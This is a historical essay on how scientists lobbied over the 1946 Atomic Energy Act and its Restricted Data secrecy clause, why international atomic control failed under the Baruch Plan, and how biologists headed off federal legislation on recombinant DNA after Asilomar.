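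Lawyers from Snyder's office, not the scientists, drafted the replacement for May–Johnson, although Wellerstein says that it "looked like something the scientists would have written". Snyder had already told Truman what was wrong with May–Johnson. The scientists had influence because they had found officials who agreed with them, but it was strongest while those officials controlled the text. Once McMahon introduced the bill, other senators could amend it.

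### What the Senate committee changed

McMahon's special committee held hearings on the bill from 22 January to 4 April 1946. The drafters tried to separate science from technique in the section on information, then section 9, titled "Dissemination of Information". Basic scientific information, which anyone could publish, included theory and "all results capable of accomplishment". The processes for achieving those results counted as related technical information, which the commission could restrict under the Espionage Act, the general law against spying. The bill still called for "maximum liberality" in releasing it. Wellerstein slightly overstates the bill's openness when he says that it at first had no secrecy provisions whatsoever.

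Hewlett calls the distinction unworkable. A bomb designer, for example, has to know how readily a plutonium nucleus splits, which is also a fact of nature.

News of a Soviet spy case broke on 16 February. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected, and the Canadian police arrested 22 people. According to Wellerstein, General Groves had leaked the story to the press. Groves wasn't very worried about what the spies had learned, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered really important. But the leak badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. McMahon called a closed session at which Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents.

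The case probably hastened a change that was coming anyway. Hewlett thinks the committee's members had always cared more about protecting "the secret" than about scientific freedom, and that the spy case reinforced this priority. The senators also had a respectable legal reason to tighten the bill. Secretary of War Patterson told them that the Espionage Act did not clearly forbid passing on military information by word of mouth unless the government could prove subversive intent. The Act also did not cover information that private individuals had discovered themselves. The original bill relied entirely on the Espionage Act for secrecy, so it had the same gaps.

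In March the committee voted 10–1, with McMahon dissenting, to adopt an amendment from Senator Vandenberg that created a military board to sit alongside the commission. *Brass Hats Scheme to Keep Control of Atomic Energy* (Morrow, 1946), published in the socialist weekly The Militant, reported that the board could appeal to the President against any decision of the civilian commission. Morrow was hostile to the plan and described the vote as an endorsement of control by "the military clique". But McMahon, a Democrat with no sympathy for The Militant, also warned that the "liaison" formula would give the military a check on the commission.

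The public protest that followed was the scientists' last big success. The Federation and its lay allies urged people to write to the Senate, and the committee narrowed the amendment in April. Under the Act, the resulting Military Liaison Committee can contest only decisions on military applications. It must first take its objection to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and the matter reaches the President only if one of them agrees. But the military kept a valuable power, because the liaison committee itself decides which matters relate to military applications. The Act lists some of them, including the allocation of fissionable material for military research and the control of information about making and using weapons.

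The committee rewrote the section on information in the same month, renumbering it as section 10 and retitling it "Control of Information". It stopped trying to separate basic from technical information and deleted the declaration that made free dissemination the main principle. In the opening statement of policy, it put "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security" above every other aim. One draft would have let the Secretaries of War and the Navy add their own rules on military information.

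In place of the old distinction, the senators created Restricted Data. It covers "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", and all data on producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whereas other national defence information is secret only once an official classifies it. The commission can change the status of Restricted Data only by releasing it, after finding that publication would not harm the country's defence. Lawyers later called such information "born secret" or "born classified".

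Wellerstein traces this odd construction to a series of awkward drafts in which the senators tried to let the commission enforce secrecy without letting it make things secret. Congress would set the outer limit of secrecy in the statute, and the commission could only narrow it. But Congress drew that limit around nearly the whole field, so it restrained officials less than it might appear to. Hewlett's more mundane explanation is that the definition described the existing situation, since the Army's wartime rules still covered all this information in April 1946. Both explanations can be true, and under either one the senators need not have wanted a clause as sweeping as later officials took it to be.

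Scientists did not fight Restricted Data as they had fought May–Johnson. Wellerstein argues that this was because their movement had lost its energy by then and most of them just wanted a law that did not put the military in charge of everything.

### The House and the conference

On 1 June the full Senate debated the bill for little more than two hours and passed it by voice vote. TIME reported that the committee's text passed with only two minor amendments.

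The House was much more hostile. Conservatives called the bill a liberal plot to give the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored it in the House, replied that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary, whereas free research could preserve a lead in science. Opponents proposed to bar the declassification of military information and to require a unanimous vote of the commission before it released anything. They also proposed the death penalty for disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States. The most drastic amendment would have returned the Manhattan Project to military control for another five years.

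The House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July, but the bill had come closer to failing than that majority suggests. Opponents had moved to send it back to committee, which would probably have killed it so late in the session. By Hewlett's account, the motion was defeated by only nine votes, so many members who voted for the bill must have been willing to let it fail shortly before.

The bill then went to a conference committee of both chambers. The House version put one military representative on the commission. TIME reported that the senators, led by Vandenberg, insisted on an all-civilian commission until the House backed down. Vandenberg's own amendment had given the military a formal voice, so his opposition to giving it a seat suggests that he had meant what he said about liaison. Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado defended the Senate's strict patent clause for 90 minutes.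 According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the conference removed most of the substantive House amendments. Two that stayed were the death penalty and a requirement that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigate everyone with access to Restricted Data.

Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist, had just returned from Washington, where he and George Valley of MIT had lobbied for the Association of Cambridge Scientists. "The bill is terrible but not as bad as it might have been," he said in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. He thought it gave only the appearance of civilian control. It kept three provisions the scientists had opposed: the liaison committee, the strict security rules and the clause that let the military make atomic weapons with the President's approval. Furry also complained that the commission had to give the committee all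 its information while the committee could keep its own files closed. The statute does not fully support this complaint. It requires the commission to keep the committee informed about military applications, and the committee to keep the commission "fully informed" about the atomic work of the War and Navy Departments. But an officer could satisfy that duty with a summary, so Furry may have been thinking more of practice than of the text.

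### The case for a victory

Atomic Archive describes the outcome as a victory for supporters of civilian authority, which is fair as far as control of the programme is concerned. The May–Johnson bill would have left daily business to an administrator and a deputy, either of whom could have been a military officer. The Act instead put five full-time commissioners in charge and required the President to tell the Senate what qualified each nominee. He couldn't dismiss them merely because he thought the national interest required it.

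The statute has kept the Army out without explicitly requiring the commissioners to be civilians. It bars them from any other employment, and it waives the laws against officers holding civil posts for only one job, the head of the Division of Military Application.

The Act also required the President to transfer to the civilian commission every atomic weapon and weapon part that the government owned, along with the plants. The President and the Bomb records that under Truman, officials feared the military might use the weapons too soon, and the commission kept almost the entire stockpile. The May–Johnson bill did not promise civilian custody of the weapons, which was probably the most concrete meaning of "civilian control" in 1946.

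Some of the original bill's openness also survived. The commission had to distribute enough fissionable material to permit "widespread independent research", and its research contracts could not forbid publication except where the law did. The scientists had complained that there was nothing to enforce May–Johnson's instructions to encourage research. The Act repeated such instructions in firmer language, although it too left most of the judgement to the commission. Under Section 8, any provision of the Act that conflicted with a later international agreement would lose its force. This addressed another of the scientists' complaints, that May–Johnson made no allowance for such an agreement.

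Wellerstein describes the final law as half free and open, half very restrictive. McMahon said at the time that the contradiction was deliberate, so that people would have to work out a policy between the two extremes, but Wellerstein openly doubts this.

### What the Act cost

The commission first met in November 1946, at Oak Ridge, and adopted the declassification system that Groves had set up for the Army. Under the Act, someone had to review each of the hundreds of thousands of wartime documents before it could be published. The commission took over in January 1947 but did not release a substantial amount for more than a year. In August 1948 it lifted restrictions on mathematics, instruments, and research in the physical and biological sciences, so long as the work did not involve fission, weapons or the properties of the heaviest elements. Physicists still could not do unclassified work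 on uranium, plutonium or reactors. Most of the scientists who had opposed the May–Johnson bill's power over fission research worked in these fields.

For decades it was unclear whether Restricted Data included discoveries that private persons made without government help. In 1947 the Attorney General told the commission that Congress probably had meant to include them, but he thought applying the clause to private work was "not lacking in difficulties" and suggested an amendment. Congress did not act. The question mattered little while the government owned the whole industry, but it became pressing in 1960, when several companies began to explore the gas centrifuge, a machine that might make it possible to enrich uranium in a small, easily hidden plant. By 1964 the commission's staff had drafted a rule that applied to a private inventor even if he had never worked on a government atomic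 project. A lawyer in the Justice Department doubted that Congress had intended such a drastic step. In 1967 the New York City Bar Association called the statutory basis for the rule "fragile" and the rule itself unconstitutional.

Wellerstein thinks the Act's drafters did not have private discoveries in mind, because they were creating a government monopoly. The law review article takes a similar view. Patterson's testimony counts somewhat against this view, since he had explicitly told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not cover what private persons discovered. But a witness raising the point isn't evidence that the members adopted it. In 1979 the government used the clause to get a court order stopping The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher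 court has ruled on whether the clause is constitutional.

Civilian custody of the weapons didn't last either. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military held nearly every weapon in the stockpile, though it could not use them without presidential authority. This required no amendment to the Act, because Section 6 had always allowed the President to direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Truman chose to leave the weapons with civilians but Eisenhower didn't, so the scientists had won civilian custody only for as long as the President chose it.

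The Act also broke the wartime partnership with Britain. It barred the United States from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and its rules on Restricted Data blocked most other exchanges. Britain and Canada had contributed people and technology to the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt and Churchill had made agreements in 1943 and 1944 about sharing the results. The Senate had not seen these agreements. McMahon told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." Resentment of the Act was one reason Britain built its own bomb, and Congress did not restore full cooperation until 1958. Scientists who had wanted freer exchange between countries got nearly the opposite, although they had not asked for the ban on exchange and could hardly have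 known about the agreements.

Some of the disappointment had more to do with politics than with the text of the Act. David Lilienthal, a New Dealer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, became the commission's first chairman after bitter confirmation hearings in early 1947. By the spring of 1948 some of his natural allies had lost patience with him. *Atomic Shield*, by Hewlett and Duncan, quotes an angry letter to him from Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for McMahon's bill. Ridenour blamed the commission's failings on its reluctance to do anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces". Lilienthal had reason to be careful. The first commissioners' terms all ran out after two years, and in a July 1948 statement (Truman Library, 1948) Truman complained that Republican leaders had refused to take up his renominations and had then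 extended the terms for only two years. Truman was running for election and was not a neutral source, but the episode shows that civilian commissioners still depended on a Congress that had come within nine votes of sending their law back to committee.

The loyalty investigations did the most personal harm. The Act told the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who would have access to Restricted Data. People the Army had cleared during the war could carry on only until the new investigations were complete. Edward Condon, the physicist who had advised McMahon's committee on the bill, became the best-known target of the suspicion that followed. In March 1948, when he was director of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee, which hunted for Communists, called him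 "one of the weakest links in our atomic security", mostly because of whom he knew. The commission reviewed his file and cleared him in July. He left the government in 1951 for a job at the glass company Corning. In 1954 the Navy suspended a clearance he needed there, a few months after a security board had granted it, and he gave up the job.

The Act was only partly responsible for all this. The subcommittee could have attacked Condon without it, and from 1947 Truman's loyalty programme applied to federal employees in every field. In Condon's case the civilian commission behaved well and a military department behaved badly, which rather supports the scientists' original preference for civilian control. But they had campaigned for a law that would free them from Army security officers, and the law that passed had the FBI investigate their friendships.

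### Was military control a real threat?

Some historians object to how the scientists and McMahon presented the fight, as one between civilian and military control, because the May–Johnson bill also provided for a commission that civilians could run. Vincent Jones makes this point in the Army's official history of the Manhattan Project and credits McMahon with framing the issue that way. The WWII Museum says that civilians were supposed to hold the two top posts, and that the President could appoint officers only when he declared a threat to security. On this view, "civilian against military" was partly a campaign slogan, and the two bills differed more on secrecy, research and property than on who would be in charge.

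Wellerstein's comparison of the secrecy clauses strengthens the objection. Under May–Johnson, the commission would have set guidelines for what was secret, officials would have stamped documents accordingly, and the Espionage Act would have applied to those documents much as it did to Army and Navy papers. He concludes that on secrecy the 1946 Act "ended up being much worse than May-Johnson". If he is right, the scientists fared worse on secrecy, which many of them had complained about since the war, under the law they supported than they would have under the bill they defeated.

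The slogan did exaggerate what was in May–Johnson, but many members of Congress wanted military control. The House voted to put an officer on the commission, and some members wanted to give the whole project back to the Army until 1951. A law like May–Johnson, with a part-time commission and an administrator who could be a serving officer, would have given them much more opportunity to establish military control. The campaign for civilian control achieved the seemingly technical provisions that prevented military control: full-time commissioners, no waiver for officers, and civilian ownership of the weapons.

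The point about secrecy is harder to answer. May–Johnson would have given its commission almost unlimited discretion, so after the Gouzenko spy case the commission might have imposed rules as strict as those on Restricted Data. But it could also have relaxed them later without asking Congress, whereas the 1946 definition of Restricted Data has survived with little change. The scientists' success in delaying the legislation also worked against them here, because a law passed in the autumn of 1945 would have come before the case became public.

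The slogan may have contributed to the result. It brought in people who knew nothing about fission, which complaints about classifying technical data could not have done. But the public also learned from it that the danger lay in who sat on the commission. When the senators wrote a secrecy clause for civilians to enforce, the scientists could not call it military control, and they had not prepared the public for any other objection.

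## Why did the same scientists fail to win international control?

The scientists who fought over the May–Johnson and McMahon bills had a larger aim than domestic law. They wanted international control, which meant putting the dangerous parts of atomic energy under a world authority before an arms race could start. Drueding describes this as the goal they most wanted and least understood how to pursue. Even so, the U.S. government adopted a version of their plan and took it to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union refused it, and by the end of the year the talks had failed.

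### How the scientists' plan reached the government

Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to support international control in 1944 and left the meeting thinking he had made an impression. But according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he mostly made Roosevelt wonder whether he was a security risk.

In June 1945 seven scientists at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory argued in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts. They argued that cornering the world's uranium would not work either, since the Soviet Union almost certainly had some, and that a larger stockpile would not bring safety, because an enemy who struck first could still destroy the major cities. The remaining option was an international agreement, and they thought its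 chances depended on how the United States first revealed the bomb. They proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. The Interim Committee reconsidered the question on 21 June and still advised using the bomb on Japan. Vaynman (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes the scientists' plea for a long-range policy aimed at international control and observes that it was still unanswered sixty years later.

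Franck and his colleagues expected other countries to make up the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. They judged the politics less well. They wrote that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent a treaty, reasoning that Soviet leaders would also dread losing Moscow. But the historians Zaidi and Dafoe rely on find little sign that Stalin feared either the bomb or an arms race. When the scientists proposed methods of control, such as rationing uranium ore, they also assumed the mutual trust and willingness to give up some sovereignty that a negotiator would have to obtain.

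After Hiroshima, governments quickly took up the idea. On 15 November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada committed to seeking international control. Their reasons were that the bomb was more destructive than any known weapon, that no adequate defence existed and that no country could keep a monopoly. The Federation was telling its audiences much the same thing. Zaidi and Dafoe say that domestic pressure forced Truman to commit before his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. So public campaigning, in which the scientists were prominent, probably affected American policy. The historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks it also took away some of Truman's bargaining power.

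In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, and Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for it. The committee gave the work to David Lilienthal, three company executives and Oppenheimer, who taught the others nuclear physics and dominated the drafting. He had first outlined his plan at a meeting of the Los Alamos scientists' association. The Department of State's press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) dates the report's publication to 28 March.

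In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and carry out every dangerous activity itself. They thought the obvious scheme, in which countries promised not to make bombs and inspectors checked, was too weak. If governments could run their own mines and plants, an inspector would have to judge what each government meant to do with the product. Under the proposed authority, a national plant for any dangerous activity would be a violation whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its own plants among countries so that none would gain too much if the system collapsed. It would also do research, partly to attract good scientists.

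Countries could still run power reactors on fuel that the authority had "denatured" by adding another isotope to make it useless for bombs. Denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. Groves asked a group of project scientists to examine it, and they warned against relying on it to delay a bomb by even a year unless one could be reasonably sure that no plants existed to reverse the process. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the technique has never fulfilled the hopes for it.

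The United States would hand over, in stages, its information, its plants and finally its bombs, but the consultants set no date for it to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might save a well-equipped country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme.

Members of the Federation were delighted with the report. "We clasped the new bible in our hands and went out to ring doorbells," William Higinbotham recalled.

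### What Baruch changed and why the Soviet Union refused

The day before Acheson's committee delivered its plan, Truman and Byrnes chose Bernard Baruch to present it. Baruch, an elderly financier, was acceptable to Congress and to conservatives, and Truman gave him power to make policy. When Oppenheimer heard, he told Higinbotham, "We're lost." Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and brought in banking associates as advisers. He presented his own version on 14 June, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a counterproposal on 19 June. The table is based on Zaidi and Dafoe's summaries.

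| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The authority owns all mining, refining and production of fissionable material | Private industry does the mining and refining; the authority runs only what endangers world security, and licenses or inspects the rest | Stay in national hands |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up in the last stage | The United States gives up little in the early stages; a survey of Soviet resources comes first | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
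| Violators | A balance of plants among countries limits what any violator gains | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly by atomic attack | Each country punishes violations under its own law |
| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Abolished on atomic matters | Kept |

The Soviet Union found the order of steps in Baruch's plan the hardest part to accept. The survey would have shown the Americans where Soviet uranium and atomic plants were while the United States still had its bombs and could abandon the process with little to lose. Several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, so it was reasonable to fear that the survey would help them choose targets. *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs during most of the transition. Soviet officials also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any controlling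 body, and the veto was their protection against that.

Baruch made abolishing the veto his main demand, although Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann considered this pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it even if it cast a veto, and the real sanction was war. But Baruch had stressed this demand so much to the American public that he had little room to compromise.

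Stalin had reasons to refuse that had nothing to do with Baruch. By August 1945 he had fully committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Historians doubt that Moscow expected anyone to accept Gromyko's plan either, since it required the United States to disarm almost at once. When the Baruch Plan came to a vote in December 1946, ten countries supported it and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The UN commission formally declared a deadlock in the spring of 1948.

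### Why the methods that moved Congress did not work

In the fight over May–Johnson, everyone the scientists had to persuade was in Washington and answered to American voters. International control also needed Stalin's consent. He seems to have made Soviet atomic policy personally, and no pamphlet or radio talk in the United States could pressure him. Szilard published an open letter to him in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the movement's magazine, asking him to speak directly to the American people. In early 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard under the Logan Act, which forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments that have a dispute with the United States. The employees who asked in a 2026 letter for an international effort on AI also need the consent of governments they cannot lobby.

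The scientists had little influence over the American side either. Senator McMahon had wanted their help, but Baruch had no obligation to them and held no hearings at which they could object. In May, after some urging from the New York scientists' association, he appointed the physicist Richard Tolman as his scientific adviser. Tolman brought in several people the movement trusted, but Baruch kept his changes.

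The Federation made no public comment on Baruch's appointment. By Drueding's account, the scientists left the political manoeuvring to Oppenheimer and worked only on building public support for the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They later hid their discouragement for fear of harming the talks. Their silence was understandable, since an attack on their own country's negotiator might have helped Moscow, but they had stopped the May–Johnson bill by protesting publicly. Oppenheimer was also a poor choice to rely on, because Truman had taken a dislike to him the previous autumn and kept him away from policy.

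At the United Nations, scientists from different countries did agree. In September 1946 the commission's technical committee reported unanimously that no scientific obstacle prevented effective control. Baruch called this the "first and almost the last time" that the Soviet delegation agreed with the American one. But the committee explicitly declined to say whether control was politically possible.

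The public campaign continued on a large scale through the National Committee on Atomic Information, which the Federation and eleven civilian groups had set up in November 1945. By June 1946 the committee had sold 30,000 copies of the leaflet *Education for Survival*. In 1945 a supporter could ask a congressman to vote against May–Johnson, but the leaflet told readers to let their congressmen know they were expected to banish "both the causes and the weapons of war". Members had no way to vote for that, and voters would not notice if a member failed to achieve it.

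Public opinion was also less favourable than the sales suggest. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans told pollsters they did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. A month later 67 per cent liked the idea of the great powers agreeing never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 per cent wanted control through the Security Council. On 1 July 1946, two weeks after Baruch's speech, the Navy's test at Bikini Atoll immediately sank only two of 73 ships, and press reports suggested that the scientists had exaggerated.

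The domestic campaign had also taken up much of the scientists' time. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, thinks that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy and thought into civilian control than into examining their government's plans for international control. Congress was still working on McMahon's bill when Baruch spoke.

### Was agreement ever possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have changed the result. They think better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. The deepest obstacle in their account is that inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Many American officials also supported international control only weakly, because they valued the US atomic monopoly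 and expected it to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where both countries had equal forces or the Soviet Union accepted a junior position.

The best argument that Stalin might have accepted international control is that nobody made the Soviet Union a fair offer. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, wrote in 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to reveal both before he decided whether to continue negotiating. If Wallace was right, Stalin's refusal reveals little about how he would have answered a better plan. The Franck Report offers another version of the argument, since it warned before Hiroshima that using the bomb without notice could destroy the trust an agreement needed. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated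 that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating, which would mean that the obstacle was partly Stalin himself.

For 1946, Zaidi and Dafoe have the stronger case. The Acheson–Lilienthal report also let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage, so sending it to the United Nations unchanged would not have answered Wallace's objection. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. It is less clear what an approach before Hiroshima might have achieved, because most of the evidence about Stalin's intentions dates from after the bombing, and Zaidi and Dafoe admit that historians have less evidence about the Soviet side. But Klaus Fuchs was already passing secrets to Stalin from inside the Manhattan Project, so American frankness might have earned less trust than Franck hoped.

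If Stalin would have refused any plan, the collapse of the talks is evidence about the early Cold War, but hardly any evidence of how well the scientists lobbied. A fairer test is what they got from their own government. They helped make international control official policy within months, and a plan that was largely Oppenheimer's work became the basis of the American proposal. They then lost control of the text because of one appointment. They had also lost control when senators rewrote the secrecy clauses of McMahon's bill, but there they could campaign against particular amendments and sometimes win.

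### The movement's decline

The Federation was in financial trouble before the talks failed, for reasons common to lobbies and largely unrelated to the Soviet Union. By September 1946 it owed $10,000, after spending about $23,000 between January and August. The first appeal from Einstein's Emergency Committee had raised nearly $100,000, but the committee would have lost its tax exemption if it had given money to an organisation that lobbied Congress. According to Drueding, the scientists set up another educational body in December 1946 to receive some of the money.

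The National Committee on Atomic Information broke down over fear of Communists. In July 1946, while Congress was finishing McMahon's bill, an investigator for the House Un-American Activities Committee accused the scientists at Oak Ridge of subversion. Higinbotham began to watch his colleagues for signs of the Communist party line. According to an informer's report in FBI files studied by the historian Jessica Wang, someone from the Federation told the Attorney General on 26 July that Communists were trying to take over his organisation. Two days later the information committee dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher. Its leaders said they wanted a better-known director, but Melcher had already complained of red-baiting. Thirteen of the 14 staff resigned. Condon left the Emergency Committee a week later.

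Once the talks had stalled, the scientists could not agree on what to ask for. Some wanted a world government and others wanted to keep supporting the United Nations, while Urey considered an alliance against totalitarian states. In April 1948 only eight of the Emergency Committee's twelve members signed a statement of its position. Its fundraiser concluded that he could not appeal for money without a clear purpose, and the committee stopped raising money that June, which crippled the educational groups that depended on it. Charles Ferguson, a later president of the Federation of American Scientists, writes in *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* that by then some members of the Federation had come to think the United States needed atomic weapons to contain the Soviet Union. The first major split came in 1949–50, over whether to build the hydrogen bomb.

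Many scientists went back to their laboratories. Smith thought this almost inevitable, since the talks were hopeless and the government was taking on scientists as advisers, which gave them another way to be heard. Drueding puts more weight on intimidation. The government funded much of physics and could deny clearances on vague grounds, and it did so to people far less famous than Condon. The physicists John and Hildred Blewett waited seven months to start work at Brookhaven National Laboratory before officials denied them clearance and limited them to unclassified work. By 1950 the movement had more or less shut down. That January, the computer pioneer J. W. Mauchly lost his clearance partly because someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy, which had been the law since 1946.

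## How did biologists avert a federal law on recombinant DNA, and what followed?

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979, but Congress passed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. A law had looked likely early in 1977, when the Carter administration was preparing a bill, senior members of both chambers had taken up the subject, and many biologists were asking for national legislation. By the end of 1978 the bills had lapsed. The country still relied on safety rules that biologists had largely written, and NIH was about to relax them.

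### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

The biologists started the public argument over their own work, when few people outside their field knew of any reason for one. To make recombinant DNA, a researcher uses an enzyme to cut DNA from two organisms so that the cut ends stick together. One piece is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy. The researcher puts the combined ring into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene as it multiplies. Most laboratories used K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that scientists had grown for decades. Other strains live in the human intestine, so a dangerous gene in K-12 might conceivably reach people.

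In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Microbiologists who heard of the plan urged him to drop it, and he did so early in 1972 (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). In a letter published in July 1974, Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments they found most worrying, such as those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

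About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to end the pause. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the meeting in detail. Donald Fredrickson became director of NIH later in 1975 and ran its policy on recombinant DNA until 1981. On the third evening of the meeting, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they might be liable for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labor could end up with the final say over their experiments. This made the scientists keener to settle the rules themselves. The next morning they voted to resume work under safeguards, with only four or five opposed. One of the dissenters, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, had warned of the recommendations "crystallizing into legislation".

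NIH turned the Asilomar agreement into detailed guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976. They banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment. Time's *Doomsday* describes the lowest level, P-1, as ordinary laboratory precautions, for work such as putting harmless bacterial genes into *E. coli*. It describes the highest, P-4, as a sealed laboratory with airlocks, showers and glove cabinets, for work with animal tumour viruses or primate cells. Some of the riskier experiments also required "biological containment", the use of microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

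NIH could enforce the guidelines by taking away researchers' grants, and other federal agencies that funded research soon adopted the same rules. But companies that paid for their own experiments could ignore them. The drug manufacturers' trade association adopted the guidelines as its standard, but they were not legally binding.

Cities and states could also make their own rules, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, did. Its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had a long-standing quarrel with Harvard and told reporters that something might crawl out of a laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". In the summer of 1976 the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the research at Harvard and MIT, and later extended it by four months. It also appointed a review board of eight citizens, which recommended allowing the research. In February 1977 the council let it go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than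 NIH's.

### Why many biologists wanted a law

A federal law could have covered industry, which the guidelines did not, and stopped every city from writing its own rules. At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar, said there was an "urgent need" to extend the guidelines, in an enforceable form, to work without federal funds. She added that NIH was the wrong agency to enforce them because it was a principal sponsor of the research. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) includes her talk.

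The second argument mattered more to universities. Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York had also held hearings, and researchers could imagine having to choose jobs based on local rules about plasmids. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, calls this "Balkanization" one of the most serious threats of the period.

Federal officials first looked for a way to regulate the research under existing law. A committee of federal agencies, chaired by Fredrickson, had its lawyers examine four statutes, including those on workplace safety and toxic substances. On 17 March 1977 Fredrickson told a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment (*Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232*, 1977) that no statute or combination of statutes clearly covered all the research. A regulator who interpreted one of them broadly enough to cover it would probably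 be challenged in court. The committee therefore recommended a new law under which NIH's parent department, Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), would license laboratories and register projects. A single national standard would override state and local rules.

Some leading scientists had already begun to worry. On 23 February, NIH had invited a group of them to read passages from the draft bills, including provisions for heavy penalties. Fredrickson writes that the bad-tempered forum two weeks later, where protesters chanted "We shall not be cloned", ended their remaining indifference.

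### Kennedy's bill

Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, introduced the administration's proposal as S. 1217 on 1 April 1977. He then rewrote it so thoroughly that Fredrickson no longer considered it the same bill. The table compares Kennedy's version as of July 1977 with a milder bill that House members drafted the following winter. The penalties in the Senate column come from Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a 1977 opinion piece against the bill. The House column is based on *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memorandum by Burke Zimmerman, a member of the House subcommittee's staff.

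| | Kennedy's S. 1217, July 1977 | House interim bill, early 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new national commission of 11 members, six of them non-biologists | The Secretary of HEW |
| Safety rules | The commission sets standards and licenses laboratories | The NIH guidelines' sections on containment and experiments apply to everyone |
| Inspection | Federal inspectors, about 50 in the first year | The secretary, who may leave most of it to local committees |
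| Penalties | Loss of licence; fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation | Loss of HEW grants; a $5,000 civil fine; a court injunction |
| Stricter local rules | Allowed | Only if necessary to protect health or the environment |

Kennedy had a sensible reason for wanting a separate commission. His committee argued that HEW should not regulate the research because NIH, part of HEW, funded so much of it. Singer had made nearly the same point about NIH in March, and the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had also called NIH's role as both sponsor and regulator a conflict of interest.

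But people who ran laboratories saw the commission very differently. Biologists would have been a minority on it, although the six other members could have been doctors or physicists. At least a third of each local safety committee would have been non-biologists with no connection to the institution. Researchers also feared that the bill's definition of recombinant DNA would spread to other kinds of genetics, which the Senate staff denied. Biologists had asked for a law to protect them from city councils, but this bill would have added a federal regulator and still left Cambridge free to do the same thing again. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported "deep concern" that federal legislation would let states and cities set still stricter limits or ban the research outright.

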